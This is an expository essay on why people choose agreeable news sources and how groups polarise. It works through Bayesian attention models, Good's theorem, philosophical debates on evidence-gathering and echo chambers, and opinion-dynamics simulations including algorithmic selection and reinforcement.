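
Even people who have no doubts about their sources must decide how to spend their time. In an example from Vaccari's *Belief patterns with information processing* (2024), two people put the probability of a claim at 70 and 30 per cent. Both see a summary that takes no effort to read and is right 60 per cent of the time. It supports the claim, so their estimates rise to 78 and 39 per cent. The details are right 80 per cent of the time but take effort to read. Only the doubter, still unsure after the summary, finds the effort worthwhile. The details contradict the claim, so his estimate falls to 14 per cent while the believer's stays at 78. This would look like biased interpretation to an onlooker. The example also fits Garrett's finding that readers spent longer on articles that challenged them.

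Che and Mierendorff (2018), in *Optimal Dynamic Allocation of Attention*, study a reader who will vote for a right-wing or a left-wing candidate and must also decide which source to follow and for how long. The right-wing candidate is the better choice in state R, and the left-wing candidate in state L. Her belief $p$ is the probability she gives to R.

A right-wing outlet nearly always runs stories that favour R, so a reader learns very little from each one. But if the true state is L, the outlet sometimes finds proof of L that is too strong to ignore, and publishes it. Such proof arrives at rate $\lambda$, so its chance of arriving in a short time $dt$ is $\lambda\,dt$. If the true state is R, it never arrives. The left-wing outlet nearly always runs stories that favour L, and publishes proof of R only if R is true, also at rate $\lambda$.

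The reader gives a share $\alpha$ of her attention to the left-wing outlet and the rest to the right-wing one. As long as no proof appears, her belief changes according to

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\lambda(2\alpha-1)\,p(1-p)$$

If she follows only the right-wing outlet ($\alpha = 0$) and sees no proof of L, her belief in R rises, because the absence of that proof is weak evidence for R. If she follows only the left-wing outlet and sees no proof of R, her belief in R falls for the same reason. If she divides her attention equally and sees neither proof, the two effects cancel out and her belief stays the same.

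Let $\lambda = 1$, and suppose a right-leaning reader who gives R a 0.8 chance of being true follows the right-wing outlet for one unit of time. If L is true, proof appears in that time with probability $1-e^{-1}$, or 63 per cent. She gives L a 0.2 chance, so she expects to see proof with probability 0.126. If she sees none, which she expects with probability 0.874, her odds on R rise from 4 to $4e \approx 10.9$, which raises her belief in R to 0.916. A left-leaning reader who starts at 0.2 and follows the left-wing outlet drops to 0.084 unless proof of R appears.

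### Why choice can't shift a belief on average

The right-leaning reader's belief ends at 0.916 with probability 0.874 and at zero otherwise, so on average it is 0.8, exactly where it began. This holds for every Bayesian and every source. The expected posterior equals the prior:

$$\sum_{\text{reports}} P(\text{report})\,P(\text{claim}\mid\text{report}) = P(\text{claim})$$

If she expected to be more confident tomorrow, she would already have a reason to be more confident today. So she can't use her choice of outlet to push her belief in a direction she likes. The voter with the friendly adviser couldn't either, because her confidence had an 80 per cent chance of rising to 90 and a 20 per cent chance of falling to 40, so it stayed at 80 on average.

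Her choice of outlet affects how her confidence is likely to change. If the right-leaning reader follows the left-wing outlet instead, she has a 51 per cent chance of becoming certain of R and a 49 per cent chance of falling to 60 per cent confidence. Her own side's outlet will probably make her slightly more confident, with a small chance of proving her wrong.

These averages use the reader's own probabilities, so someone who knows that R is true would make a different forecast. The right-leaning reader will certainly rise to 0.916, because there is no proof of L to find. The left-leaning reader will find proof of R 63 per cent of the time. The other 37 per cent of the time he will miss it and drop to 0.084, which widens the gap between the two readers from 0.60 to 0.83. In that case their choice of sources has polarised them, even though both followed Bayes' rule exactly.

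But most such pairs come much closer together, and the average gap across many pairs falls from 0.60 to 0.36. Che and Mierendorff prove that readers of like-minded outlets polarise, but they measure polarisation by the distance between the median belief above one half and the median belief below it. A reader who finds proof against her view changes sides. This distance can therefore grow even when many readers change sides, because those who stay have become more extreme.

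### When readers choose the other side

Che and Mierendorff find that one of three strategies is always best. The reader can vote at once. She can use what they call own-biased learning, following a like-minded outlet until it publishes proof against her view or she is sure enough to stop. Or she can use opposite-biased learning, following an opposing outlet and growing less sure of her view as long as it publishes no proof that she is right. If she becomes undecided, she divides her attention between both outlets until one of them publishes proof.

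In Che and Mierendorff's model, a partisan outlet publishes a story favouring the other side only if the evidence is overwhelming. Someone with firm beliefs therefore reads a like-minded outlet to look for evidence that she is wrong. Che and Mierendorff compare her to a mathematician who is convinced of her proof and checks it for errors. A moderate who leans right reads a left-wing outlet in the hope of finding proof that her view is correct.

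Their two-period example shows why the choice depends on how sure the reader is. She gets 1 for a correct vote and −1 for a wrong one. She can read for at most two periods, and each period of reading reduces her payoff by 0.125. An outlet that could publish proof does so with probability 0.85.

| | Reader 70% sure | Reader 80% sure |
|---|---|---|
| **Like-minded outlet, then vote** | | |
| Chance of a wrong vote | 4.5% | 3.0% |
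| Average periods of reading | 1 | 1 |
| Average payoff | 0.785 | 0.815 |
| **Opposing outlet, read again if no proof** | | |
| Chance of a wrong vote | 1.6% | 1.8% |
| Average periods of reading | 1.41 | 1.32 |
| Average payoff | 0.793 | 0.799 |

If the reader who is 70 per cent sure finds nothing in the like-minded outlet, she becomes 94 per cent sure and stops. If she finds nothing in the opposing outlet, she falls to 26 per cent and needs to read more. The opposing outlet is slower but more accurate, and she finds the accuracy worth the wait. The reader who is 80 per cent sure has less to gain from that accuracy. If they had only one period to read, both would choose the like-minded outlet, because finding nothing in the opposing outlet would lead them to vote for the side they had thought less likely.

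When time is continuous, a reader of a like-minded outlet stops once another moment of reading costs more than it is likely to gain. The chance per unit of time that she will discover a mistake is $\lambda(1-p)$, and correcting it is worth 2, so she stops when $2\lambda(1-p)$ equals the cost $c$. With $\lambda = 1$ and no discounting, the best strategies are:

| Cost per unit of time | Follow an opposing outlet | Follow a like-minded outlet | Vote at once |
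|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50–93% sure | 93–95% sure | Over 95% sure |
| 0.2 | 50–78% sure | 78–90% sure | Over 90% sure |
| 0.3 | Never | 50–85% sure | Over 85% sure |

When information costs little, nearly everyone who reads at all should start with an opposing outlet. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that cheap online news pushes truth-seekers into echo chambers. But when information costs more, like-minded reading can leave people permanently wrong. At a cost of 0.2, the right-leaning reader who starts with a belief of 0.8 in R stops reading once that belief reaches 0.9. If L is true, she has a 44 per cent chance of stopping before she finds the proof, and she then has no reason to look again.

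Che and Mierendorff expect readers to turn to like-minded outlets as a deadline approaches, because there is less time to follow up an inconclusive search. They cite Stroud's finding from 2004 survey data that partisan news choices became more common as the American election drew near. But campaigns also stir up party loyalty, so a growing taste for agreement would explain Stroud's finding equally well.

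The argument's weakest point is its assumption that a like-minded outlet will publish decisive bad news about its own side. If the outlet would suppress such news, readers learn nothing when it reports none, and a reader who knows this gains nothing from following it. A reader who wrongly trusts the outlet becomes more confident every day for no good reason, and an outsider could predict which way her belief will move.

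### Diverging on the same evidence

Some Bayesians polarise even without choosing different sources. Danenberg (2026), in *Bayesian Polarization*, a paper first circulated in 2025, considers people with beliefs about several issues at once. In his main example, two people want to know whether liberal or conservative policy is better on the economy and on immigration. Their starting beliefs are:

| Best policies | Liberal-leaning person | Conservative-leaning person |
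|---|---|---|
| Liberal on both | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| Liberal on the economy only | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Liberal on immigration only | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Conservative on both | 1/8 | 3/8 |

The two people then learn that the best policies are either liberal on both issues or conservative on both, but not which. Each person rules out the mixed cases and rescales the remaining probabilities. On each issue, the belief that liberal policy is best rises from 62.5 to 75 per cent for the liberal-leaning person and falls from 37.5 to 25 per cent for the conservative-leaning person.

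Two people who give the same evidence the same likelihood ratio must move in the same direction, as shown earlier. Here the two people agree about what the evidence means for each complete package of policies, but not about what it means for the economy alone. The liberal-leaning person thinks that if liberal economic policy is best, liberal immigration policy probably is too, so for him, learning that the issues go together favours liberal economic policy with a likelihood ratio of 1.8. For the other person, the ratio is 1/1.8.

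Danenberg shows that this kind of divergence can last even after endless evidence of the same kind, as long as the evidence never reveals which package is right. With two issues and two positions on each, divergence on both issues can last only if the evidence shows that the issues line up in this way. With more positions, other evidence can also sustain the divergence, but not evidence that systematically pairs a high value on one issue with a low value on the other.

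The result needs more than one issue. As Danenberg recounts, Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff proved in 2013 that when beliefs concern a single scale with finitely many positions, the same public evidence cannot shift one Bayesian's whole belief distribution up and another's down. The two Bayesians' average estimates can still move apart.

There is a limit with several issues too. In the example, each person has ruled out the mixed packages, so both become more confident that liberal policy is best on both issues and also more confident that conservative policy is best on both. A poll that asked about the economy and immigration separately would show the two people moving apart, while a poll that asked about whole packages would show them moving in the same direction on every package.

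## Whether choosing agreeable sources is irrational

A reader with little time can have good reasons to pick a like-minded outlet, as the attention models show. A reader who turns down an opposing article is harder to defend if reading it would take her no money, time or effort. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that looking at free evidence before deciding never lowers a rational person's expected utility. Philosophers still disagree about what his proof assumes, and about whether a choice of evidence can be irrational in the way a belief can.

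### Good's theorem

Suppose our voter is 60 per cent sure that the wage bill helps, and wants only to vote correctly. She can read a newspaper hostile to the bill, which she expects to run a critical story with probability 0.8 if the bill harms and 0.4 if it helps. If she votes without reading, she votes yes and has a 60 per cent chance of being right. If she reads a critical story, her confidence in the bill falls to 43 per cent and she votes no. If she finds no such story, it rises to 82 per cent and she votes yes. Reading therefore raises her chance of voting correctly to 68 per cent. Had she started at 80 per cent, reading would not have raised that chance, like asking the hostile adviser earlier, but it would not have lowered it either.

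For the general proof, let $u(a,h)$ be the payoff from action $a$ when $h$ is true, and let $P(h,e)$ be her probability that $h$ is true and that she will see evidence $e$. The left side below is her expected payoff if she looks first, and the right side is her expected payoff if she doesn't:

$$\sum_e \max_a \sum_h P(h,e)\,u(a,h)\;\ge\;\max_a \sum_e\sum_h P(h,e)\,u(a,h)$$

If she doesn't look, she has to choose one action for every case. If she looks, she can still choose that action, but she can also switch when the evidence favours another. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to taxation. A government that picks the best tax regime for each state does at least as well as one that imposes a single regime on the whole country.

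The proof requires that looking takes no time or money and doesn't affect whether the bill helps. The voter must also expect to update her beliefs by Bayes's rule and act on the result. Finally, $u$ depends only on the action and the facts, so it leaves out any pleasure she takes in a belief.

In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), Kelly recounts how a friend begged the American philosopher C. S. Peirce not to read a certain newspaper in case it changed his mind about free trade. The friend argued that Peirce already accepted the true doctrine and, being no expert, might fall for fallacies. This was bad advice if Peirce could judge the newspaper properly, because he would give weak arguments little weight. It makes sense only if Peirce expected those arguments to fool him. Someone who refuses to read a free opposing article must therefore think it isn't worth the time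 or effort, doubt her own judgement, or want something besides a good decision.

Good's theorem is a much weaker objection to ordinary selective exposure. If our voter has time for only one article, the theorem doesn't settle which she should read. And if she reads purely for comfort, refusing the opposing article may be her best choice once we count her pleasure, though she would have to concede that she isn't refusing it in order to vote better.

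Ahmed and Salow argue that even someone who always follows Bayes's rule can have reason not to look at evidence. Suppose a clock has a single hand, no markings and 60 possible positions, numbered from 0 to 59. A gambler who glances at it can tell where the hand is only to within one position. For 60 cents, she can buy a bet that pays $1 if the number is odd, or one that pays $1 if it is even. If the hand is at 53, she can tell only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so she buys the bet on even and loses. Wherever the hand points, looking leads her to buy the losing bet, so she does better by not looking and not betting.

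Ahmed and Salow argue that she can't tell exactly which positions her glance has ruled out, so she can't work out the answer from the fact that only position 53 leaves exactly those three possibilities. With these bets, the result also depends on her treating the three positions as equally likely. If the glance made her 80 per cent sure of the middle one, she would win.

### Finding real flaws in opposing evidence

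Kelly discusses an experiment in which people who disagreed about whether the death penalty deters murder read the same studies, some supporting each side, and ended up further apart. A dogmatist could reach this result by reasoning that her view is true, so any evidence against it must be misleading. Kelly objects that the dogmatist's beliefs would then depend on the order in which she met the evidence. If two equally reliable experts contradicted each other, she would believe whichever she consulted first.

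But the people in such experiments usually examine opposing studies more closely rather than ignore them, and many of the flaws they find are real. Kelly argues that a real flaw is a good reason to reject a study, even if the reader would have missed it if she had liked the conclusion.

A reader can also search for other explanations of a result. Suppose one study finds that jobs fell after a wage rise, and another finds that they didn't. At face value, each has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of its own conclusion. Each also has a hidden weakness, such as a factory that closed or opened in the same year, which lowers the ratio to 1.5 for a reader who notices it. Our voter, who puts the probability of job losses at 25 per cent, looks for a weakness only in the first study, while her neighbour, who puts it at 75 per cent, looks only in the second.

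| | Voter | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 25% | 75% |
| Neither study checked | 25% | 75% |
| Only the opposing study checked | 11% | 89% |
| Both studies checked | 25% | 75% |

Two people can read the same data and each know of an alternative explanation that the other has missed. Kelly counts this as a difference in evidence, broadly understood, because how strongly data support a claim depends on which rival explanations a person knows. Each person's belief may therefore fit the evidence they have. He adds that scientists also spend more effort on results that conflict with an accepted theory than on results it already explains, and few people call that irrational.

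Kelly concedes, though, that anyone who knows about this bias should be less confident in beliefs that have probably benefited from it. In the example, the voter should suspect that the study she didn't check has a weakness too. If she is sure that its weakness is just as big, she should go back to 25 per cent.

Another of Kelly's examples is closer to choosing a newspaper. Suppose everything you know about a man called Leopold comes from someone who passes on only the bad news about him. You can reasonably think badly of Leopold, but only until you learn that the good news is being left out. Kelly's argument therefore defends people who don't know that their surroundings give them one-sided news, but it is a much weaker defence of someone who chose a slanted paper because of its slant.

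Kelly could allow that a wish for comfort sometimes leads people to good reasons. He cites Robert Nozick, who openly wanted to refute arguments that we have no free will or knowledge. Any real flaw Nozick found would count just as much as one found by an opponent. But someone who read only for comfort might never open the opposing study, and so would find no flaws in it.

### Predictable polarisation from reasonable steps

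As shown earlier, a Bayesian cannot expect her own research to push her in a particular direction. Dorst (2023) points out in *Rational Polarization* that people can often predict which way their research will push them. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen was choosing between Harvard and Oxford. Most Oxford students accepted a philosophical distinction that most Harvard students rejected. Cohen had no opinion about it, but he could predict which opinion he would form at each university, even though his choice of university was no evidence for or against the distinction.

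Dorst argues that this kind of drift can be rational when evidence is ambiguous, meaning that a rational person can't be sure how she ought to respond to it. His main example is a word puzzle. Haley sees some letters with gaps, such as P·A·ET, and has seven seconds to decide whether a word fits (here, "planet" does). A fair coin toss determined whether she got a puzzle with a solution (heads) or one without (tails).

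Haley finds half of the words that exist. If she finds one, she knows that the coin landed heads, and if she doesn't, she wonders whether she has missed something obvious. Dorst supposes that real words leave subtle hints, and that Haley should respond to a hint even though she can't be certain she has noticed one. The table compares her confidence in heads with that of an ordinary Bayesian who learns only whether the search succeeded.

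| Case | Chance | Ordinary Bayesian | Haley |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a word and she finds it | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| There is a word and she misses it | 25% | 33% | 67% |
| There is no word | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| Average | | 50% | 58% |

Haley is at least as accurate as the ordinary Bayesian in every case, but she can expect her confidence in heads to rise. Thomas, who gets a real word only when the coin lands tails, can expect his confidence in heads to fall to 42 per cent.

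Dorst tested this with real puzzles. People in Haley's position ended with an average confidence in heads of 57.7 per cent, and people in Thomas's position with 36.3 per cent. Other participants saw marbles drawn from urns, which gave evidence that was sometimes weak but clear in meaning. Their opinions diverged significantly less, so a general tendency to underreact to weak evidence probably can't explain the whole gap. But the experiment doesn't show that the participants were rational, because people who unreasonably discounted a failed search would also have produced a gap.

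The case where Haley misses the word is the hardest to accept. If she knows how the model works and notices that she is 67 per cent confident, it seems she should be able to infer that there must be a word. Dorst replies that she may know how confident she is without knowing how confident she ought to be. So the argument depends on whether a rational person can doubt her own rationality. Dorst proves that if she can't, she can never expect the same update both to improve her decisions and to shift her confidence in a particular direction.

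Each puzzle has a small effect, but the effects add up. With Dorst's numbers, after 100 puzzles in which exactly half the coins landed heads, Haley will typically be about 97 per cent sure that more than half did. If she is 90 per cent sure that she will end up at least 90 per cent confident of this, and she trusts her future opinion, she should already be at least 81 per cent confident. She isn't, so she can't regard the whole series as good for her accuracy.

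In Dorst's solution, Haley forgets the letters after each puzzle but keeps her opinion about the coin. Each new puzzle then looks worthwhile when she reaches it, though she would have turned down the whole series at the start. Dorst thinks it is reasonable to forget details that don't matter. He accepts that some philosophers will demand a stricter standard, one that allows an expected drift but not a confident prediction of extreme views.

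Dorst compares looking for a flaw in an argument to looking for a missing word, because a reader who finds nothing can't be sure that nothing is there. People are better at finding flaws in arguments they disagree with, so a reader who wants accuracy has reason to examine those. In his model, when both sides' articles are too polished for her to find flaws, she should often choose the side she thinks more likely to offer a good argument, usually her own. When the articles are poor, she should choose the opposing one and look for its mistakes. Dorst calls this account of how people choose what to read speculative. If they chose purely for comfort, he would have to give it up, but he could still say that they responded reasonably to what they read.

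### Whether people ought to look for evidence

Suppose our voter has read only articles in favour of the bill, and she is as confident as those articles warrant. Many philosophers would say her belief is justified, even if she should have read more. On this view, called evidentialism, a belief is justified when the evidence a person has supports it. Kelly similarly treats how long someone spends on an argument as a practical matter, which can depend on whether she has a plane to catch. *Justification, Responsibility, and a Duty to Acquire Evidence* (2023), a dissertation that defends evidentialism, allows that a belief may be justified only because its holder failed to look further.

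Flores and Woodard (2023) disagree. In *Epistemic norms on evidence-gathering*, they argue that gathering evidence is subject to epistemic norms, which are standards that concern truth and knowledge rather than morality or self-interest. They see no important difference between responding badly to evidence and gathering it badly, and they point out that we criticise people for both. For example, a juror who slept through the defence case might reach a verdict that fits everything she heard, but few people would call her a good judge of the facts.

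An evidentialist can answer that the juror failed in a moral duty to the defendant. But someone who reads only one side of an old historical dispute harms nobody, and we might still call him careless about the truth. Still, nobody has to investigate every question, and pursuing one topic means neglecting others. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* describes an argument by the philosopher David Thorstad that people with limited minds can have reason to avoid more evidence because it would clutter their minds. Any duty to look further must therefore depend on what a person is trying to find out, or on how firmly she holds an opinion.

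In *Evidentialism and Having Evidence*, McGrath suggests as a compromise that evidentialism is right about justification, but that justification differs from what a person ought to do. Much of the dispute is then about what kind of mistake our voter made. If she avoided the other side purely for comfort, Flores and Woodard could say that she failed as an inquirer. Evidentialists could still call her belief justified if she didn't realise what she was doing, but they would have to concede that the justification doesn't excuse her choice. If she did realise, that knowledge would be part of her evidence and should make her less confident.

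### Missing voices and distrusted voices

Nguyen (2018), in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, distinguishes two situations that people often confuse. In an epistemic bubble, other voices are missing, perhaps by accident. In an echo chamber, which Nguyen defines more narrowly than usual, members have learned to distrust outsiders.

If our voter's friends happen to share only articles that favour the bill, she is in a bubble. As in the earlier example, one report of likely job losses would raise her belief in them from 25 to 40 per cent. But suppose a podcaster has told her that the opposing newspaper prints such reports whatever the facts. She thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that this warning is true. If the warning is false, she thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the paper would print the report if losses were coming, and a 40 per cent chance if they weren't. When the report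 appears, her belief in job losses rises only to 30 per cent, while her confidence in the warning rises to 67 per cent.

Bubbles and echo chambers therefore need different remedies. Showing people what they have missed can burst a bubble, but Nguyen argues that it may strengthen an echo chamber. Members of an echo chamber may reason well and still go wrong because they trust the wrong people. They need reasons to trust outsiders again, and Nguyen thinks that escape may require them to rebuild their beliefs almost from scratch. Neither remedy would do much for someone who knows that the opposing newspaper is reliable but hates reading it, so Nguyen would have to add a third case if people chose sources purely for comfort.

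Begby (2022) argues in *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers* that people may do nothing wrong by seeking out an echo chamber. Where misinformation is common, an echo chamber may be their best protection, even if the result is bad for society. Good's theorem implies that a perfect Bayesian has no reason to avoid a dishonest newspaper if reading it takes no effort, because she can discount its claims. Avoiding it therefore helps only if checking claims takes effort or some falsehoods would fool the reader, and both are true of most people. But a member of a group that spreads falsehoods can justify her choice in the same way, and the group protects her only if she was right about whom to trust. Someone who joined for comfort couldn't use Begby's argument, even if the group happened to keep out false stories.

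### When stubborn individuals help a group

A habit that makes individuals less accurate can still help a community. In *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?*, Gabriel and O'Connor study this with a model in which people try out options, share the results and learn which option is best. The options are like slot machines with unknown chances of paying out, and biased members resist results that conflict with what they already believe.

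Suppose doctors know that an old drug cures half of their patients. A new drug cures 60 per cent, but nobody knows this yet. If doctors try the new drug on ten patients, there is a 17 per cent chance that it will cure fewer than five. Doctors who all trusted that result might abandon the new drug, and then nobody would collect the data that could correct the mistake. A few stubborn doctors would keep using it and eventually show that it works better. Gabriel and O'Connor find that moderate confirmation bias often helps a group in this way, because the group considers more options before settling on one.

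Too much bias has the opposite effect. *Confirmation Bias and Group Leaning* (2026), a later chapter on the same model, explains that people who resist contrary evidence too strongly can't abandon bad beliefs, so the group stays polarised and fails to learn. In a talk at LSE, Kevin Zollman described a related model in which biased scientists do better than unbiased ones, but small changes in who is connected to whom can make the biased group do very badly.

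The stubborn doctors produce new evidence and share it, whereas our voter only chooses which evidence to read. Her loyalty to one newspaper helps others only if it keeps a neglected argument in circulation or pays for reporting that they also see. A group could also benefit from people who defend an idea purely for comfort, as long as they kept testing it and reported the results honestly. But Gabriel and O'Connor would have to concede that such people have no reason to stop defending the idea when the evidence turns against it, which is when their bias starts to harm the group.

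## Simulations of groups whose members pick similar views

Apart from the doctors in the last example, the people in the models so far learn on their own. Real voters also argue, share articles and copy their friends. Researchers in opinion dynamics simulate these exchanges with hundreds of simulated people, each assigned a number that represents their opinion. The simulated people meet repeatedly, and a fixed rule changes their numbers after each meeting. On a scale from 0 (strongly against the wage bill) to 1 (strongly in favour), our voter might start at 0.7 and her neighbour at 0.3.

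If people who meet always settle on the midpoint between their views, and anybody can meet anybody, everyone eventually agrees. To produce lasting disagreement, a modeller has to add another assumption, and the result depends heavily on which one.

### Ignoring people who are too far away

One common addition is bounded confidence, where people ignore anyone whose opinion is too far from their own. Two people meet at random. If their opinions are no more than $\varepsilon$ apart, both move to the midpoint, and otherwise neither changes. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, voters at 0.7 and 0.5 would both move to 0.6, but our voter and her neighbour would ignore each other. When opinions start evenly spread, the number of large clusters at the end is roughly $1/(2\varepsilon)$, rounded down. That gives five clusters at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, two at 0.2 and one at 0.3.

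People in this version don't choose whom they meet. Sîrbu, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion polarization*, changed that, with online platforms in mind. If $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the opinions of persons $i$ and $j$, the chance that $i$ meets $j$ is

$$p_i(j) = \frac{d_{ij}^{-\gamma}}{\sum_{k\neq i} d_{ik}^{-\gamma}}$$

At $\gamma = 0$, meetings are random. Suppose the voter has only two peers, at distances of 0.1 and 0.4. At $\gamma = 1$ their weights are 10 and 2.5, so she meets the nearer one 80 per cent of the time. At $\gamma = 2$ the weights are 100 and 6.25, and this rises to 94 per cent. For someone in the middle of 500 evenly spaced people, the chance of meeting a person within 0.1 also rises, from 20 per cent at $\gamma = 0$ to 74 per cent at $\gamma = 1$ and 99 per cent at $\gamma = 2$.

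Sîrbu and colleagues simulated 500 people, usually 85 times for each setting. At $\varepsilon = 0.32$, random meetings produce one cluster, but at $\gamma = 1.6$ the average is close to two. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, where random meetings already produce two clusters, a higher $\gamma$ raises the number towards three. Small populations and populations that start with a gap in the middle split more easily.

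Selection also makes opinions settle more slowly. When $\varepsilon = 1$, nobody ignores anybody and the population always ends up in one cluster, but at high $\gamma$ many clusters survive for a long time first. At $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the number of meetings needed before opinions settle grows roughly as $\exp(\gamma^{3.4})$. On that curve, settling takes 2.7 times as long at $\gamma = 1$ as with random meetings, and 53 times as long at $\gamma = 1.5$. Sîrbu and colleagues conclude that a real population might not reach agreement in the time available.

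They call the result polarisation, but no opinion in this model ever moves outside the range that people started with. Two people who meet either move closer together or stay where they are. A moderate can become more extreme, as when someone at 0.55 meets someone at 0.75 and moves to 0.65, but the other person becomes more moderate by the same amount. Suppose opinions start evenly spread from 0 to 1 and end in two equal clusters at 0.25 and 0.75. The lower and upper halves of the population already averaged 0.25 and 0.75 at the start, so they are no further apart, and the average distance between two people picked at random has fallen from 0.33 to 0.25. The population has lost its moderates and extremists, and the two clusters no longer influence each other, but this isn't issue polarisation as defined earlier.

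The model also doesn't show why people meet others like themselves. A high $\gamma$ could represent the effect of an algorithm, a preference for agreement or greater trust in people with similar views.

### Averaging and biased interpretation

In *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization*, Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2012) examine whether like-minded company alone can drive groups apart. They start from a classic model by the statistician Morris DeGroot, in which people repeatedly adopt a weighted average of their own opinion and their contacts' opinions. They prove that disagreement between people in contact never grows in this model, however like-minded the contacts are.

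Suppose everyone in one group rates the wage bill at 0.6, everyone in an equally large group rates it at 0.4, and three-quarters of each person's contacts belong to their own group. A supporter hears an average opinion of 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.55 and adopts it, while an opponent moves to 0.45. This halves the gap between the groups, from 0.20 to 0.10. If nine-tenths of contacts came from a person's own group, the gap would shrink only to 0.16, so stronger selection slows agreement but doesn't reverse it.

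Dandekar and colleagues then add biased interpretation. Let $x$ be a person's support for the bill, $s$ the average support among her contacts, and $b$ her bias. If she gives no separate weight to her old opinion, her new one is

$$x_{\text{new}} = \frac{x^b s}{x^b s + (1-x)^b(1-s)}$$

The rule is easier to read in terms of odds:

$$\frac{x_{\text{new}}}{1-x_{\text{new}}} = \left(\frac{x}{1-x}\right)^{b} \times \frac{s}{1-s}$$

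At $b = 0$ she adopts her contacts' average, and at $b = 1$ she multiplies her existing odds by her contacts' odds. In the second case, a supporter at 0.6 who hears 0.55 rises to 0.65, even though her contacts' view is milder than her own. She keeps rising as long as her contacts lean her way.

Here is where the two groups end up, starting from 0.6 and 0.4:

| Contacts in own group | Bias $b$ | Long-run opinions |
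|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.4 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.6 | 0.88 and 0.12 |
| 75% | 1 | Approaching 1 and 0 |
| 90% | 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.4 | 0.96 and 0.04 |

Dandekar and colleagues prove the general rule for two equal groups. Let $h$ be the number of own-group contacts for each contact in the other group. If $b$ is at least 1, the groups go to opposite extremes. If $b$ is below 1 but at least $2/(h+1)$, they settle into a lasting disagreement. If $b$ is below $2/(h+1)$, they agree. This lower threshold is 0.5 when 75 per cent of a person's contacts are in their own group and 0.2 when 90 per cent are.

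Selection separates groups, but pushing them towards extremes requires a further assumption. Under that assumption, selection still has a large effect. With a bias of 0.4, the share of like-minded contacts determines whether the groups agree completely or end up almost at opposite extremes.

A strongly biased reader can become more extreme even without choosing news that matches her views. Suppose a reader with $b = 2$ starts at 0.6 and sees balanced news ($s = 0.5$). She moves to 0.69, then 0.84, and eventually to certainty. Dandekar and colleagues present this as the pattern in the death penalty experiment that Kelly discussed, where people read the same mixed evidence and moved further apart. But the model also implies that people who kept reading would become certain, which the experiment didn't show.

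The word "bias" may also mislead. At $b = 1$ the formula is Bayes's rule with the contacts' odds in place of the likelihood ratio. A voter would drift in this way if she heard the same friends repeat the same views every week and counted them as new evidence each time, even if she had no wish to protect her opinion.

Recommendation algorithms can also make opinions more extreme. Suppose 60 per cent of the books a reader owns support the wage bill, and treat that share as her opinion. One algorithm that Dandekar and colleagues study picks one of her books at random and recommends the most similar title. About 60 per cent of its recommendations support the bill, so if she accepts them all, her opinion stays the same. Another algorithm recommends the best match to all her books. With enough books and readers, that match always supports the bill, so her opinion becomes more extreme even if she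 accepts books from both sides equally readily. The first algorithm makes her opinion more extreme only if she is biased. If she accepted 60 per cent of the supporting books and 40 per cent of the opposing ones, 69 per cent of her new books would support the bill.

### Conversations that strengthen both sides

In the model of Baumann, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling echo chambers and polarization dynamics in social networks*, talking to someone on the same side makes people more extreme. Opinions there have no upper limit. A positive number means support, a negative one means opposition, and the size shows how strongly a person feels. Person $i$'s opinion changes at the rate

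$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = -x_i + K\sum_j A_{ij}(t)\tanh(\alpha x_j)$$

$A_{ij}$ is 1 while person $j$ is influencing person $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $K$ is the strength of social influence. The tanh function lies between −1 and 1, which limits how much an extremist can influence anyone. The parameter $\alpha$ is how controversial the topic is, and when it is high, even moderates have almost full influence. The first term, $-x_i$, makes opinions fade towards neutral when people have no contact.

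Suppose two supporters of the wage bill hold opinions of 1 and 0.5. If they averaged their opinions, both would move to 0.75. With $K = 3$ and $\alpha = 3$, the milder supporter pushes the stronger one's opinion up at a rate of 3 × tanh(1.5), or about 2.7, while fading pulls it down at a rate of 1, so the stronger supporter becomes more extreme by talking to someone more moderate.

People in this model also prefer contacts with similar opinions. The selection rule is the same as in Sîrbu and colleagues' model, with an exponent $\beta$ in place of $\gamma$. Baumann and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with $K = 3$ and found three outcomes:

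| Topic | Choice of contacts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontroversial ($\alpha = 0.05$) | Prefer similar people ($\beta = 2$) | Everyone becomes neutral |
| Controversial ($\alpha = 3$) | Random ($\beta = 0$) | Everyone moves to the same side |
| Controversial ($\alpha = 3$) | Prefer similar people ($\beta = 3$) | Two opposing camps |

Reinforcement makes people extreme, and selection determines whether they form one camp or two. With random contacts, the formula puts the tipping point between neutrality and extremism at about $\alpha = 0.54$ for these settings. At moderate values of $\beta$, one camp eventually absorbs the other, but the time this takes grows at least exponentially with $\beta$.

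Baumann and colleagues compared their simulations with Twitter debates about gun control, abortion and Obamacare, the American health-care law. In both the data and the model, the most active users held the most extreme opinions, and people's contacts tended to be on the same side of the debate. This is encouraging, but it doesn't confirm the model's mechanism, in which frequent contact makes people extreme. People on Twitter may instead post a lot because they already hold extreme views.

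### Adding news outlets and feeds

Pranesh and Gupta (2024), in *The impact of social media on polarization in the society*, extend Baumann and colleagues' model by adding the term $F_m\tanh(\alpha_m x_i)$, which represents a feed that responds to each person's opinion. If $F_m$ is positive, the feed shows her agreeable content and pushes her further in the direction she already leans. If $F_m$ is negative, she sees opposing content, perhaps because she looks for it, and is pulled back towards neutral. In their simulations, agreeable content moved the two camps further apart, while opposing content brought them closer and, when strong enough, merged them.

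That result depends heavily on the equation, in which opposing content always moderates people's views. We therefore can't use the simulations to learn whether showing people the other side would calm or provoke them.

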